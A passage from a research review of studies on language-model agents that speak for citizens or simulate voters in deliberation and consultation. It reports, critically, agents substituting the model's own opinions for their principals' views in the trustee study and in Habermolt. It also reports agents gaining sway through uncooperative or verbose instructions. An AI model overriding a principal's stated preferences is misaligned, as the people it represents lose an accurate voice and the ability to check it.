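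The records covered 1,662 of these episodes and 2,290 participants. Jarrett and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the critiques and kept 330 episodes for testing. No person or question appeared in both the training and test data. An agent therefore had to rely on what its prompt contained about the person it spoke for, including the opinion that person had just written on the same question.

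In one test episode about a wealth tax, the participant supported the tax but worried that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger trained agent agreed with the draft and raised the same worry. The smaller one praised the draft for capturing the nuances of the issue but left out the participant's main reservation.

The researchers next replaced either one person's critique or everyone's with critiques written by agents, and had the mediator revise its draft again. A separate model, trained to predict how strongly a participant would agree with a statement, scored the revised drafts. Predicted agreement dropped significantly when the agents lacked the special training. With trained agents it dropped little or not at all, even when they wrote every critique.

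This result is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. The participants wrote their own opinions, and the agents wrote only the critiques. No human rated the statements produced from the agents' critiques, so an error in the payoff model could hide a real loss. Replacing one person was also a weak test, since the mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest. When another language model compared the revised statements with the originals, even the small untrained agent did only 13% worse than the ceiling after replacing one critique, compared with 30% after replacing them all. Jarrett and colleagues recommend checking the agents with human ratings and extending them to the opinion step. They intend the agents for simulating and improving decision procedures, and don't propose them as substitutes for people accountable for decisions.

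### Getting a person's views into the agent

An agent that has to form the opinion as well needs to learn its principal's preferences, and people aren't especially good at describing them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. An agent given only a participant's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and one given only the written instructions predicted 71%. Two earlier choices were enough for an agent to predict as accurately as it did with the instructions.

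When a model wrote the instructions instead, the agent did about as well as with the choices. The information can therefore fit in a prompt, but people have trouble writing it down. When participants chose one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the more accurate one about as often as they would have by chance. Lotteries offer many similar questions, but a citizen may never have made a choice that resembles the one before a minipublic, so past behaviour could be a poorer guide there.

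People may also decide that explaining themselves isn't worth the effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analysed this as a game between two people, each with an agent. An agent that knows nothing about its principal reports the model's default position μ. The more the principal reveals, the closer the report comes to the true preference θ:

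expected report = λθ + (1 − λ)μ

λ measures how much a person reveals, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The group's decision is the average of the two reports. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference but also wants to save effort, and full disclosure would take infinite effort.

Suppose the model's default is 0 and both people want 3. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their numerical examples, each person's best choice is λ = 2/3, so both agents report 2 and the group settles on 2, although both members wanted 3. If one person wants 3 and the other −3, each has more reason to make their case, and λ rises to 8/9. The agents report about 2.7 and −2.7, and the decision is 0, the same as the two would have reached in person.

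In this model, people who agree put less effort into informing the system because each relies on the other to do it, and the default supplies what they leave out. A minority that already expects opposition would brief its agents more thoroughly. The model assumes people know the default and can calculate how far it will pull the decision, which few real users could do. Even so, a comparable pull towards sameness has been observed on a working platform.

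### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents deliberate while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file that serves as its memory. At intervals set by the user, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It can also propose a consensus statement, and it ranks all the available statements.

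The platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer one to the other. The method can find a winner even when a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each new statement goes in the middle of every agent's existing ranking until that agent next checks in, so the result can change at any time without a meeting.

By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, using a score that is 1 for texts with the same meaning. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote from memory and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, probably on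 a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747), and longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who sit through an interview may already have more unusual views. Similar opinions could also be accurate, because the users might really agree. But agreement is a poor explanation for the identical openings, and agents probably give a model's standard answer when the notes don't cover the topic. That is a serious problem for the platform's main promise, because an agent saves its user time by speaking on topics the user hasn't discussed.

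Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement. According to language-model judges, the platform's own method gave the most representative statements, while a single model told to be specific gave the ones policymakers could most easily act on. The judges compared the statements with what the agents had written and stored about their users, so errors in those texts would also affect the judgments.

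### Pluralistic agents

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, ran the largest set of experiments on such agents. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed each person and then spoke for them in a written group discussion. Another agent, the policy writer, produced a new draft after every round.

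The researchers first tried the system on invented people. In 1,000 deliberations, groups of five agents wrote rules for AI swarms, which are large teams of AI agents working together. Every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The personas rated how well policies represented their perspective, giving their own group's policy an average of 4.65 out of 5 and other groups' policies 3.97. They found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, and in other groups' policies 69% of the time. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Because nearly any policy satisfied the personas, their ratings can't show whether an agent represented anyone well.

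Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task in which the personas couldn't all get their way. Each group had to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic such as deepfakes or privacy. They measured a persona's influence by the similarity between its preferred budget and the group's:

similarity = 100 − ½ · Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ and qₖ are the percentages that the persona and the group give to priority k. If a persona wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

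In 5,947 of these deliberations, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, the speaking order and the underlying model. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Speaking later in the round also helped, probably because the policy writer had read those messages most recently. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no detectable difference. Agents running on Claude-Opus-5 had the most influence and those on Mistral-Large the least.

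In a second run of 6,000 deliberations, which used only Google's Gemini models, a group's budget was 6.2 points more similar to the preferences of a persona in the group than the budgets of groups without that persona were. This is roughly the benefit of being represented by an agent. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. If that effect is steady, going from 5 words to 100 adds about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of being represented. Going from the most to the least cooperative setting adds about another 3 points.

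A person who feels strongly about an issue might reasonably want a more forceful agent. But anyone who knows which instructions to give can get the same advantage, however strongly they feel. If everyone learns these instructions, the agents could all become long-winded and stubborn, with no advantage to anyone. A simulation that leaves such settings to chance would also misjudge which views prevail.

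### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, with quotas to match the population on age, gender, race and political affiliation. Every participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different budget topic.

| Process | What the participant did | Other contributions | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Wrote messages in the discussion | Four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
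| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent that then spoke for them | Other AI agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to the policy writer | Four mock interviews with invented people | 6.1 |

"Direct discussion" is a misleading name, since the participant was the only human involved. The 7.6 rating is for arguing with four chatbots, some of which one participant found hard to keep up with, so it doesn't measure how agents compare with a discussion among citizens. When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion among citizens, opinion split evenly between that and the agents.

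Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire about each process. On the ten-point scale in the table, the agents closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or a little over half. They closed 82% of the gap in fairness ratings, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

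Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions correctly, but the researchers didn't compare what the agents said with what the participants would have said, so these ratings don't measure accuracy. Participants may even be more satisfied with unfaithful agents. People whose agents happened to have less cooperative instructions liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves, and one participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". A mild-mannered person might enjoy having an advocate who is much tougher than they are, but that agent would be a less accurate simulation of them.

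People can feel well represented by an agent that does not reliably answer as they would. In a small British study, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people helped build agents to represent them on household energy. A model wrote a description of each person from a survey, and the person corrected it and tried out the agent during an interview of about an hour. Most came to feel well represented, and some thought the agent expressed their preferences better than they could. Participants and agents then separately answered questions about scenarios such as the smart charging of electric cars. Agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's.

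Fell calls participation a potential "overtrust engine" because helping to build an agent makes people trust it without making it accurate. Twelve participants are too few to estimate how often this happens. Most of them probably had no settled view on the smart charging of cars, so a confident-sounding agent may be supplying the opinion it is supposed to report.

### When the principal would have changed their mind

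People deliberate partly to find out what they think. In the Korean reactor poll, more than a third of the panel had no position at the start. An agent briefed by one of these undecided members on the first day would have had no position to report.

The definition of a good representative treats the preferences θᵢ as fixed, which is a problem here because deliberation can change them. Suppose Ana initially rates a strict rent cap 8 and a looser one 5, but would rate them 4 and 7 after an hour with some small landlords. If her agent secures the strict cap, the result is worth 8 by the preferences she gave the agent but only 4 by those she would have had after the discussion. The requirement of equal expected payoffs doesn't determine which rating to use, and the second depends on a conversation she never had.

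An agent could stay with the view it was given. Political theorists call this acting as a delegate, and its advantage is that Ana can check whether the agent has kept to her view. But a group of such agents can only bargain or vote. None of them can be persuaded, so the group can't be used to predict the effect of deliberation.

The agent could instead try to forecast how Ana would change. Results so far are poor, with agents changing too little in one study and too much in another. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the twins did not show the attitude change seen in their human counterparts. People with more extreme attitudes changed less, as one would expect, but twins with more extreme attitudes changed more. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, agents that started with real participants' answers to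 a logic puzzle abandoned them readily. Only 35% of a chat model's final answers, and 17% of a reasoning model's, matched the participant's initial answer.

Some of that movement was towards the right solution, which a person might also have found, but the agents' groups improved more often than the human ones, in 61% of cases with the chat model and 85% with the reasoning model, against 41% for people. When the researchers hid the other agents' messages, the reasoning agents still ended up unanimous in 91% of groups, so they had evidently followed the model's own reasoning rather than each other's. When the puzzle's cards showed ordinary words such as "maple" and "candle" instead of the usual letters and numbers, 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. An agent's change of mind can therefore reflect the model more than the person it speaks for.

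In the same political theory, a trustee uses its own judgment about what is best for the people it represents. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted each voter's choice. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be under each option in the short and long term, and chose the option with the higher weighted total.

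With most of the weight on the long term, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, in line with expert opinion. On issues where experts disagree, the votes moved towards the model's default answer, the one it gave when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with that default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters.

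Fulay and colleagues asked the models about voters' interests, which differs slightly from asking what the voters would think after a discussion. But both questions encourage the model to go beyond what the person has said, and the easiest way to fill the gap is with its own opinion. If an agent switched sides on Ana's behalf and told her that she would have come to support the looser cap, it would be acting without her authorisation, and she couldn't prove it wrong.

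The safest course is to consult the principal again before the decision. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after their agents had deliberated, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. The study had no control group that answered twice without deliberation, so much of both figures could be ordinary inconsistency. Participants were also paid to follow the process and answer questions about it, and a citizen who uses an agent to save time would probably follow it less closely.

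Habermolt's users could edit anything their agents wrote, and a weekly email pointed them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote or may never have checked it.

A correction doesn't show the platform whether the agent had misunderstood its user or the user had since changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. The answer affects what should happen to the agent's earlier contributions, which the platform currently leaves as they are. If Ana has changed her mind, those statements were accurate when the agent made them. If the agent had misunderstood her, it may have repeated the mistake in dozens of deliberations, and the results of all of them would need recalculating.

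## Simulated participants in real meetings and consultations

Some researchers have brought simulated citizens into real meetings with their own agendas. Others have used them to teach students, to test a consultation before it opens, or to advise officials and campaigners. Like Anthis and colleagues in their study of 746 people, researchers usually measure whether the people involved found the agents useful. They have checked much less often whether the agents portrayed people accurately.

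### An empty chair at a student assembly

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that has a language model speak for a person who isn't in the room. Some therapists use an empty chair to represent such a person. The idea for the tool came from an earlier student assembly, where participants had to play prepared characters and struggled to express the characters' concerns convincingly.

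The tool transcribes a discussion as it happens and sends the text to GPT-4o with a short description of the assembly. The model generates three fictional people whom the decisions might affect but whose views are missing, each with a name, income, occupation, political leaning and life story. The group picks one, and the model writes what that person would disagree with or find missing in the discussion. It can also write a question on the person's behalf.

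Fulay and Roy tried this at a three-day assembly on how a university should become more sustainable. The 19 student delegates had volunteered rather than being drawn by lot, and they were already keen on the subject. No staff took part, which left many absent people for the personas to represent. In a one-hour session, four small groups first drafted questions for a panel of experts while the tool recorded them. Facilitators then generated the personas, and the delegates discussed whether to take the personas' concerns into account.

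The model often generated personas of small-business owners and campus maintenance workers. One delegate remarked that maintenance workers would know more about waste than the president or senior researchers. Another defended a business owner called Tony, saying he did care about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. Some groups put versions of the business owners' questions on their list for the panel, including one about making sustainable practices affordable for smaller institutions. But the delegates left out most of the personas' questions, and complained that some were generic or already on the list. This may be partly because the model was prompted to keep its questions "relatively general".

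The delegates gave the tool an average of 6.2, apparently out of 7, for sparking discussion about missing perspectives, 5.6 for usefulness and 5.4 for the questions. They also reported more empathy for people with different views on sustainability than they had before the assembly, but they had spent much of the time in between talking to one another. There was no comparison group, and a facilitator asking who was missing and what they would object to might have worked just as well.

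One delegate warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it list missing points without attaching them to characters. Others liked the characters because a biography made an abstract concern feel real. The danger is that the biography also makes the concern more convincing without adding any evidence for it. GPT-4o made Tony up from a transcript of students talking and a prompt that asked for at least one person with little interest in sustainability. Thinking about small businesses was probably good for the students, but they still didn't find out whether local business owners worry about the university's climate policy, or whether the owners' real complaint is something no student or model came up with.

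Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they did not ask any business owners or university staff for their opinion of the personas. Asking the staff would have been easy, since they worked on the same campus. A later abstract of *The Empty Chair* adds that participants doubted whether models can accurately describe the views of groups that are already underrepresented.

### Missing voices from a national survey

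For *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues clustered more than 12,000 people's responses to a Dutch climate consultation and had a language model write a persona for each cluster. Sixteen master's students then discussed two policies in online groups of four: requiring homeowners to improve their homes' energy performance, and building more wind farms in the North Sea.

Every two and a half minutes, the chat froze for half a minute while an AI agent posted a message. In one session, the agent introduced a persona whose views were missing and argued from that persona's perspective, using evidence from a collection of documents. In the other session, it summarised the common ground and suggested a compromise.

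Fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned when the agent raised missing views than when it looked for common ground. In the common-ground sessions, the average opinion in two of the four groups became more extreme. Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive, and four groups are too few to establish an effect. The study had no session without AI, so it's unclear whether the personas reduced the shift or the summaries increased it.

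The students thought the personas helped more by adding arguments than by easing the pressure to agree with the group. Xia and colleagues suggest that a persona lacks the social presence of a real group member. If so, the delegate who wanted a list of points may have been right, and the personas may be unnecessary. The experiment didn't test this by presenting the same arguments without a persona.

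These personas have a much better basis than Tony because real people held the positions they defend. But their supporting evidence came from the documents, so a persona could defend a cluster's position with reasons nobody in the cluster had given.

### Agora

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded interviews with real people and simulates only their votes. An AI interviewer talked to 90 people living in the United States about their lives, the minimum wage and whether companies should hire local applicants before foreign ones. Agora uses these recordings to teach students to write a policy that people with different views can accept.

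The student writes and submits a proposal. GPT-4.1 then reads each interview and predicts how strongly that person would support the proposal, from 0 to 100. Small portraits of the interviewees appear on screen in order of predicted support. Clicking on one plays 60 to 90 seconds of clips in which the person talks about their experiences and reasons. The student can revise the proposal and watch the portraits move, and a leaderboard encourages everyone to aim for the highest support.

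In a randomised study, 44 university students used either the full version or one that showed predicted support without profiles, voices or reasons. Afterwards, the students rated how well they understood people with other opinions, and a language model scored their proposals.

| Measure | Full version | Support scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding others (out of 7) | 5.60 | 4.72 |
| Proposal is specific (out of 3) | 1.68 | 1.57 |
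| Proposal gives reasons (out of 2) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Proposal acknowledges other views (out of 1) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Overall quality (out of 1) | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Only the differences in understanding others and acknowledging their views were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The overall score is

Q = V · (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

where V is 1 for a serious proposal and 0 for anything else, and S, J and P are the scores for being specific, giving reasons and acknowledging other views. About four fifths of the gap in overall quality comes from P. Hearing the interviews therefore led students to mention other people's views more often, but there is little sign that it led them to write more precise or better-argued policies.

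The comparison was also a rather easy test, since the students in the other group could not find out why anyone objected. A harder test would give both groups the same reasons, with one group getting recordings and the other a written list.

Both groups reached about 70% to 75% predicted support, but in different ways. A student with the full version responded to worries about skilled workers by proposing a higher minimum wage for first responders. A student without the interviews admitted to adding words that masked what the proposal meant. The study may have encouraged this by paying a $50 bonus for the proposals with the most predicted support. Politicians also have an incentive to maximize support, so the exercise could teach students to be vague as easily as it could teach them to compromise.

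Unlike Fulay and Roy, Ravi and colleagues compared their simulation with the people it simulated. Before the interviews, the 90 participants had said whether they supported a $30 minimum wage and whether companies should put domestic applicants first. The model's predictions matched their answers 82% of the time on average. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how the answers were split. For example, if 80% of participants had opposed the $30 wage, a program that always predicted opposition would have been right 80% of the time on that question.

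The students spent the whole exercise trying to raise support for their proposals, but nobody asked the interviewees about those proposals. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and found that the model "acted like it never existed". The real interviewees might have ignored the subsidy too, or it might have won some of them over.

The recordings also make wrong predictions more troubling. The model chooses clips that fit the position it has predicted, so if it is wrong about someone, it presents that person's own words as evidence for a view they don't hold. A student would have little reason to doubt the prediction. Ravi and colleagues recommend asking the interviewees how they feel about the way the tool represents them.

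### Rehearsing a poll

An organiser can also use agents to test a procedure before anyone takes part. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) does this for online votes in organisations with shareholders. Its version of deliberative polling has no small-group discussions. Each voter chooses yes or no and can attach a written argument, either a new one or one somebody else has posted. There may be far too many arguments to read, so the software recommends a few for and a few against.

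Alssadi and colleagues measure how much of the debate the recommended arguments cover. For each side,

coverage = distinct reasons in the recommended arguments / distinct reasons posted so far

Suppose supporters of a basic income have posted ten reasons, and the software recommends their three most popular arguments. If all three are mainly about AI causing unemployment, they might contain only four of the ten reasons, so coverage would be 40%. Finding the set of arguments with the highest coverage is computationally hard. A simple method picks the argument with the most reasons, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new reasons. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and the researchers use it as a benchmark for the recommendations.

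The simulated voters are very simple. Each has a fixed opinion between −1 and 1, and votes yes if it is positive and no if it is negative. Random draws determine whether the voter reuses an argument, writes a new one or gives none. The study ran 400 experiments on two topics, varying settings such as the number of voters and recommendations. It also simulated voters who coordinated to manipulate the rankings. One such attack made coverage collapse, but the system resisted it much better when a link between arguments counted for more the more voters had submitted it.

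This is a sensible use of simulation because the question is mainly about software. An organiser can learn that a ranking rule is easy to manipulate without knowing how real shareholders think. But the simulated voters can't change their votes in response to what they read, so the simulator can't be used to test whether better coverage leads to better decisions.

The measure also overstates how well the system serves early voters. Someone who votes after seeing every available reason has 100% coverage, even if only two are available on each side. The experiments allow 30 reasons on each side, so this voter may have missed 28 on each.

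*Simulating Open Democracy*, a project presented at a conference in April 2026, has the more ambitious aim of predicting how different institutional rules affect consensus, using language-model agents as synthetic citizens. This requires the agents to respond to one another as people do, but simulated groups have tended to agree much more often than human ones.

### Testing with people instead

A city can also rehearse a consultation with human participants. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to play citizens of a fictional city voting on a street redesign. The plan, based on a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, would add bike lanes, greenery and benches and remove some parking spaces. One group read about it on a web page with pictures. The other got the same facts from a narrated 360-degree video that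 linked each fact to a place along the street.

Participants then talked to two AI characters. Flo answered factual questions using the city's planning documents, and Gustavo raised trade-offs and encouraged people to consider other perspectives. The study calls them personas, but neither plays a citizen, and participants knew both were AI.

People who had watched the video remembered more about the project. When talking with the characters, they also gave more positive feedback and more often named people who would benefit. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that cities use such experiments to test their information and chatbots before a real consultation. They prefer human participants partly because synthetic audiences may not reproduce the range of people's preferences.

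The video's effect on memory is another reason to use people, because a rehearsal with text-based agents, which have the briefing in their prompts, would probably have missed it. The more positive feedback should make a city cautious, though. If presenting the same facts as a video gets more approval, a city could use this kind of test to find the most persuasive presentation rather than the most informative one. The participants were also not going to lose their own parking spaces, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the street's residents would respond.

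### Systems that report disagreement

Agents that settle on one answer may be of little help to officials who want to see the main objections to a policy. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that treats failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Researchers at the United Nations University, AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria designed it around needs expressed by UN officials and other UN stakeholders.

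The user describes a policy problem, and a language model proposes a list of people the problem affects, each with demographic details and a set of values. The user can also supply this list. The agents then debate under formal rules. Each proposal must state its claim, its evidence and how the evidence supports the claim. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that doesn't answer an objection concedes the point. The program records the exchange as a graph of arguments and uses it to work out which proposals survive.

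Finally, the system writes reports that assess each proposal by different standards, such as ethical traditions or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. An official can see when a proposal does well by one standard and badly by another, and read the reasons behind each position.

These rules make it easier to trace where a disagreement comes from, but they also favour whichever agent keeps producing replies. If the model doesn't generate an answer for the agent representing fishing communities, that agent concedes. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also warn that later stages can't recover a voice missing from the original list. Because the personas start out with different values, disagreement among them is not evidence of how divided the public is.

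The system has two features for testing it on past decisions. One restricts its web searches to pages from before the decision, to see whether the system reaches the real outcome. The other changes the details of the case, to check that the model isn't just remembering what happened. These are good ideas, but the paper gives no results from them and reports no trial with policymakers or the people portrayed. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that experts should interpret the output and that nobody should regard it as a consultation with the population.

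*EJAI* (2026) applies a similar approach to disputes about data centres. Two personas argue from the same evidence, the second responds to the first, and a table summarises where they differ. The shared evidence makes it easier to see whether they disagree about facts or values. The system leaves the decision to the public.

### A trial in Rotterdam's city government

Rotterdam's city government has tested simulated citizens with its own staff. In *Filling the Empty Chair*, a master's thesis written with the city's innovation centre, Blom (2025) sought to keep residents' views from being lost as they pass through the bureaucracy. In one project, children had described in detail how they saw the future of housing in the city, but the final report reduced this to three general recommendations. Blom wanted to keep the original views in the discussion by turning them into AI personas that officials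 could talk to.

The first prototype dealt with a proposal to turn parking spaces into terraces. It used real neighbourhood statistics but fictional minutes of the council discussions. One persona was Sofia, a 24-year-old psychology student who spoke as if she had prepared a presentation. Blom then prompted the model to sound like a blunt, rough-spoken Rotterdammer, but it still sounded formal.

Statistics were also a poor substitute for knowing someone. Sofia supported her case by saying that 14.3% of young people are at risk of psychological and social problems. The same figure appears in a persona from Blom's next project, where it describes 13- to 16-year-olds.

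That project was about redesigning a playground in the Vroesenpark. Blom built eleven personas from 240 questionnaires about play equipment, including a two-year-old and a 15-year-old called Sophie, who wanted somewhere to meet friends without people thinking they were a nuisance. The questionnaires contained too little about the respondents' lives, so the model made up much of each character.

The department in charge of playgrounds saw little immediate value in the prototype. Its standard procedure left little room for open discussion, and most of the people it serves are children, which raised ethical concerns. Better data was also hard to get because officials had usually kept summaries instead of residents' own words, contractors held some of the original records, and privacy rules barred the city from sending participation data to outside AI services.

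Blom later built personas from full interviews and tried them in a policy discussion with civil servants. According to Blom, these personas preserved more of the nuance in people's views and challenged the civil servants' assumptions about what communities need. The civil servants worried about accuracy and about technology replacing direct contact with residents. Blom recruited the interviewees from friends and acquaintances, so the interviews weren't a good way to reach residents the city usually misses.

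Blom concludes that the project's main contribution was to expose how poorly the city records what citizens tell it. That seems right. If personas need full interviews to be useful, a simpler remedy would be for officials to read or listen to the interviews themselves. Unlike a recording, a persona can answer follow-up questions, but its answers are predictions of what the resident would have said. Blom envisions a future in which residents can talk to their digital representatives and correct them.

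In the Rotterdam project, a public authority tried out simulated citizens, but it is not known to have relied on them for a decision. Washington, D.C. has used AI in a consultation without simulating the public. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), residents discussed the use of AI in education both in person and online. An AI agent on the platform prompts users to reflect, but the page of other people's opinions shows those of real users.

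### Focus groups of synthetic voters

Political parties have long used focus groups, in which a researcher questions a few voters together, to find out how people talk about an issue or react to a message. Simulated voters would be cheaper and could answer within minutes.

During the 2024 British general election, the polling company Ipsos gave five AI personas campaign material to read and tracked their voting intentions. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that statements by local candidates had the largest effect, with four of the five personas coming to prefer a candidate from a party they hadn't favoured before. News summaries of the debates made little difference. The experiment can't show that candidates' statements would matter as much in a real campaign, because a persona reads whatever it is given, whereas many voters never look at a local candidate's statement.

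Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* reports that three of the five personas voted for the candidate who won their constituency, and takes this as a sign that the personas mirrored real voting patterns. Five votes are too few to show that, and voting for the winner isn't a test of accuracy, since many real voters back a losing candidate and a faithful simulation of one of them should do the same. To test the personas, Ipsos would have had to compare them with real voters who had similar profiles and had read the same material. Ipsos recommends personas mainly for early creative work.

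*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers parties a more careful way to decide when to use such groups. Its decision matrix covers what the party wants to learn, how much harm a wrong answer could do, and how firmly the simulation is based on real data. It also shows when a party should add human participants or use only people.

In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Novelli says that a party shouldn't use a simulation to understand how voters feel about an issue or how they make sense of politics. It needs to observe the silences, embarrassment and body language of a real group, which synthetic voters don't have. Simulation is more acceptable for testing a message or a position, but even then a party could use it for internal brainstorming and not to decide whether to enter an alliance.

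The simplest simulation is to have a chatbot invent a voter. Novelli warns that models do badly with outliers, who can matter a great deal in politics because they influence others. The other extreme is a digital twin of a real individual, which raises legal problems and takes a lot of computing. Novelli prefers a middle option, a synthetic population that matches the distribution of certain characteristics without copying anyone in particular.

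The matrix helps rule out the worst uses, but rating a simulation by its data could still give a party too much confidence. The studies of digital twins showed that rich data about individuals doesn't guarantee accurate answers. A party would do better to test its simulation on messages it has already shown to real voters.

A low-risk use can also become a high-risk one over time. A slogan that synthetic voters liked in a brainstorming session may become the centre of a campaign because nobody goes back to test it with real voters. An idea they disliked may never reach a human focus group, so the party would not find out whether real voters would have supported it.

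Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raised a broader concern with Karpas. Politicians help decide which issues the public thinks about. If they learn what the public thinks from AI and repeat it back, something artificial becomes part of political reality. Voters who hear a party present a view as common sense may come to accept it, and later surveys of real people would appear to confirm the simulation.

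## Checking and correcting a simulation with human data

A party or city that wants to rely on simulated citizens can test them first and use a small sample of real people to correct some of their errors. How much testing and correction is worth doing depends on how the simulation will be used.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that simulation is already good enough for pilot studies and exploring ideas. They see five obstacles to more ambitious uses. Simulated people vary too little, misrepresent some groups and are too eager to please. They may also reach human-looking answers in ways no human would, and do badly on questions unlike those in the training data. Anthis and colleagues think researchers can overcome all five, partly because developers have built current models to be assistants rather than simulators. An accurate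 simulation has to reproduce people's prejudices, which an assistant ought not to have. Fine-tuning on social science data might recover some of the lost accuracy, as might asking a model to predict people's answers as an expert would instead of playing a person.

They defend exploratory use on the grounds that a false lead does little harm there. That is true of a rehearsal, where the organiser loses only a few minutes if the agents object to a bus route on grounds that no resident shares. It is less true of experiments on institutional design, where researchers use the simulation to choose which designs get a human trial. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that Cui and colleagues' simulated psychology experiments produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people, depending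 on the model. A researcher who screened a dozen assembly designs this way could end up with a shortlist of false leads.

Most of the evidence about accuracy also concerns multiple-choice answers. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that only 11 of the 53 studies Anthis and colleagues had reviewed included any open-ended text.

### Checks that need little or no human data

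Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose three cheap checks to run before paying for a survey. They tried the checks on a content moderation task in which models played men or women and rated how harmful 160 claims would be to particular groups. The claims covered topics including abortion, immigration and sport.

The first check is for logical consistency. If simulated men give a claim an average rating of 3 and simulated women 4, a neutral or average person should land somewhere between the two. Neumann and colleagues calculate

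q = (neutral − women) / (men − women)

which has to lie between 0 and 1. A neutral rating of 4.5 gives q = −0.5, so at least one of the three ratings must be wrong. They tested 64 combinations of model, prompt and divisive topic, and only 20% passed. In the rest, the supposedly neutral answers were more extreme than those of both men and women.

The second check is whether a prompt still gives similar answers after the developer updates the model. Across three versions of GPT-3.5 released between June 2023 and January 2024, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by about two points. On LGBTQ issues, their ratings rose by almost as much with the first update, then fell by about one point with the second. An organiser who ran simulations in the summer and winter could have mistaken these shifts for changes in public opinion.

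The third check compares the answers with what people who know the subject expect. They expect men and women to agree that "A circle is round" is a harmless claim, and to differ somewhat over abortion. None of the seven models and versions matched both expectations. Four showed a gender difference on both kinds of claim, and the other three showed none on either.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the checks are easy to repeat. Someone simulating a debate about rents could test whether a persona described only as a resident gives answers between those of tenants and homeowners. Passing the checks shows only that the simulation has no obvious faults, since a model can give consistent, stable answers that are wrong. The third check has a further weakness, because an organiser with mistaken ideas about the public would reject an accurate simulation and accept one that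 matched those ideas.

### Baselines

An accuracy figure means little without a simpler method to compare it with. The right comparison depends on what the simulation is supposed to estimate.

| Quantity | Baseline |
|---|---|
| A group's opinion | The survey's overall average, used for every group |
| One person's answer | The most common answer among people with the same demographics |
| Opinion after a deliberation | The opening survey, unchanged |
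| The effect of discussion | The change when participants answer twice without discussing |

In Ratto's surveys, the overall average beat the models. A simulation that loses to it has made the organiser's picture of the groups worse.

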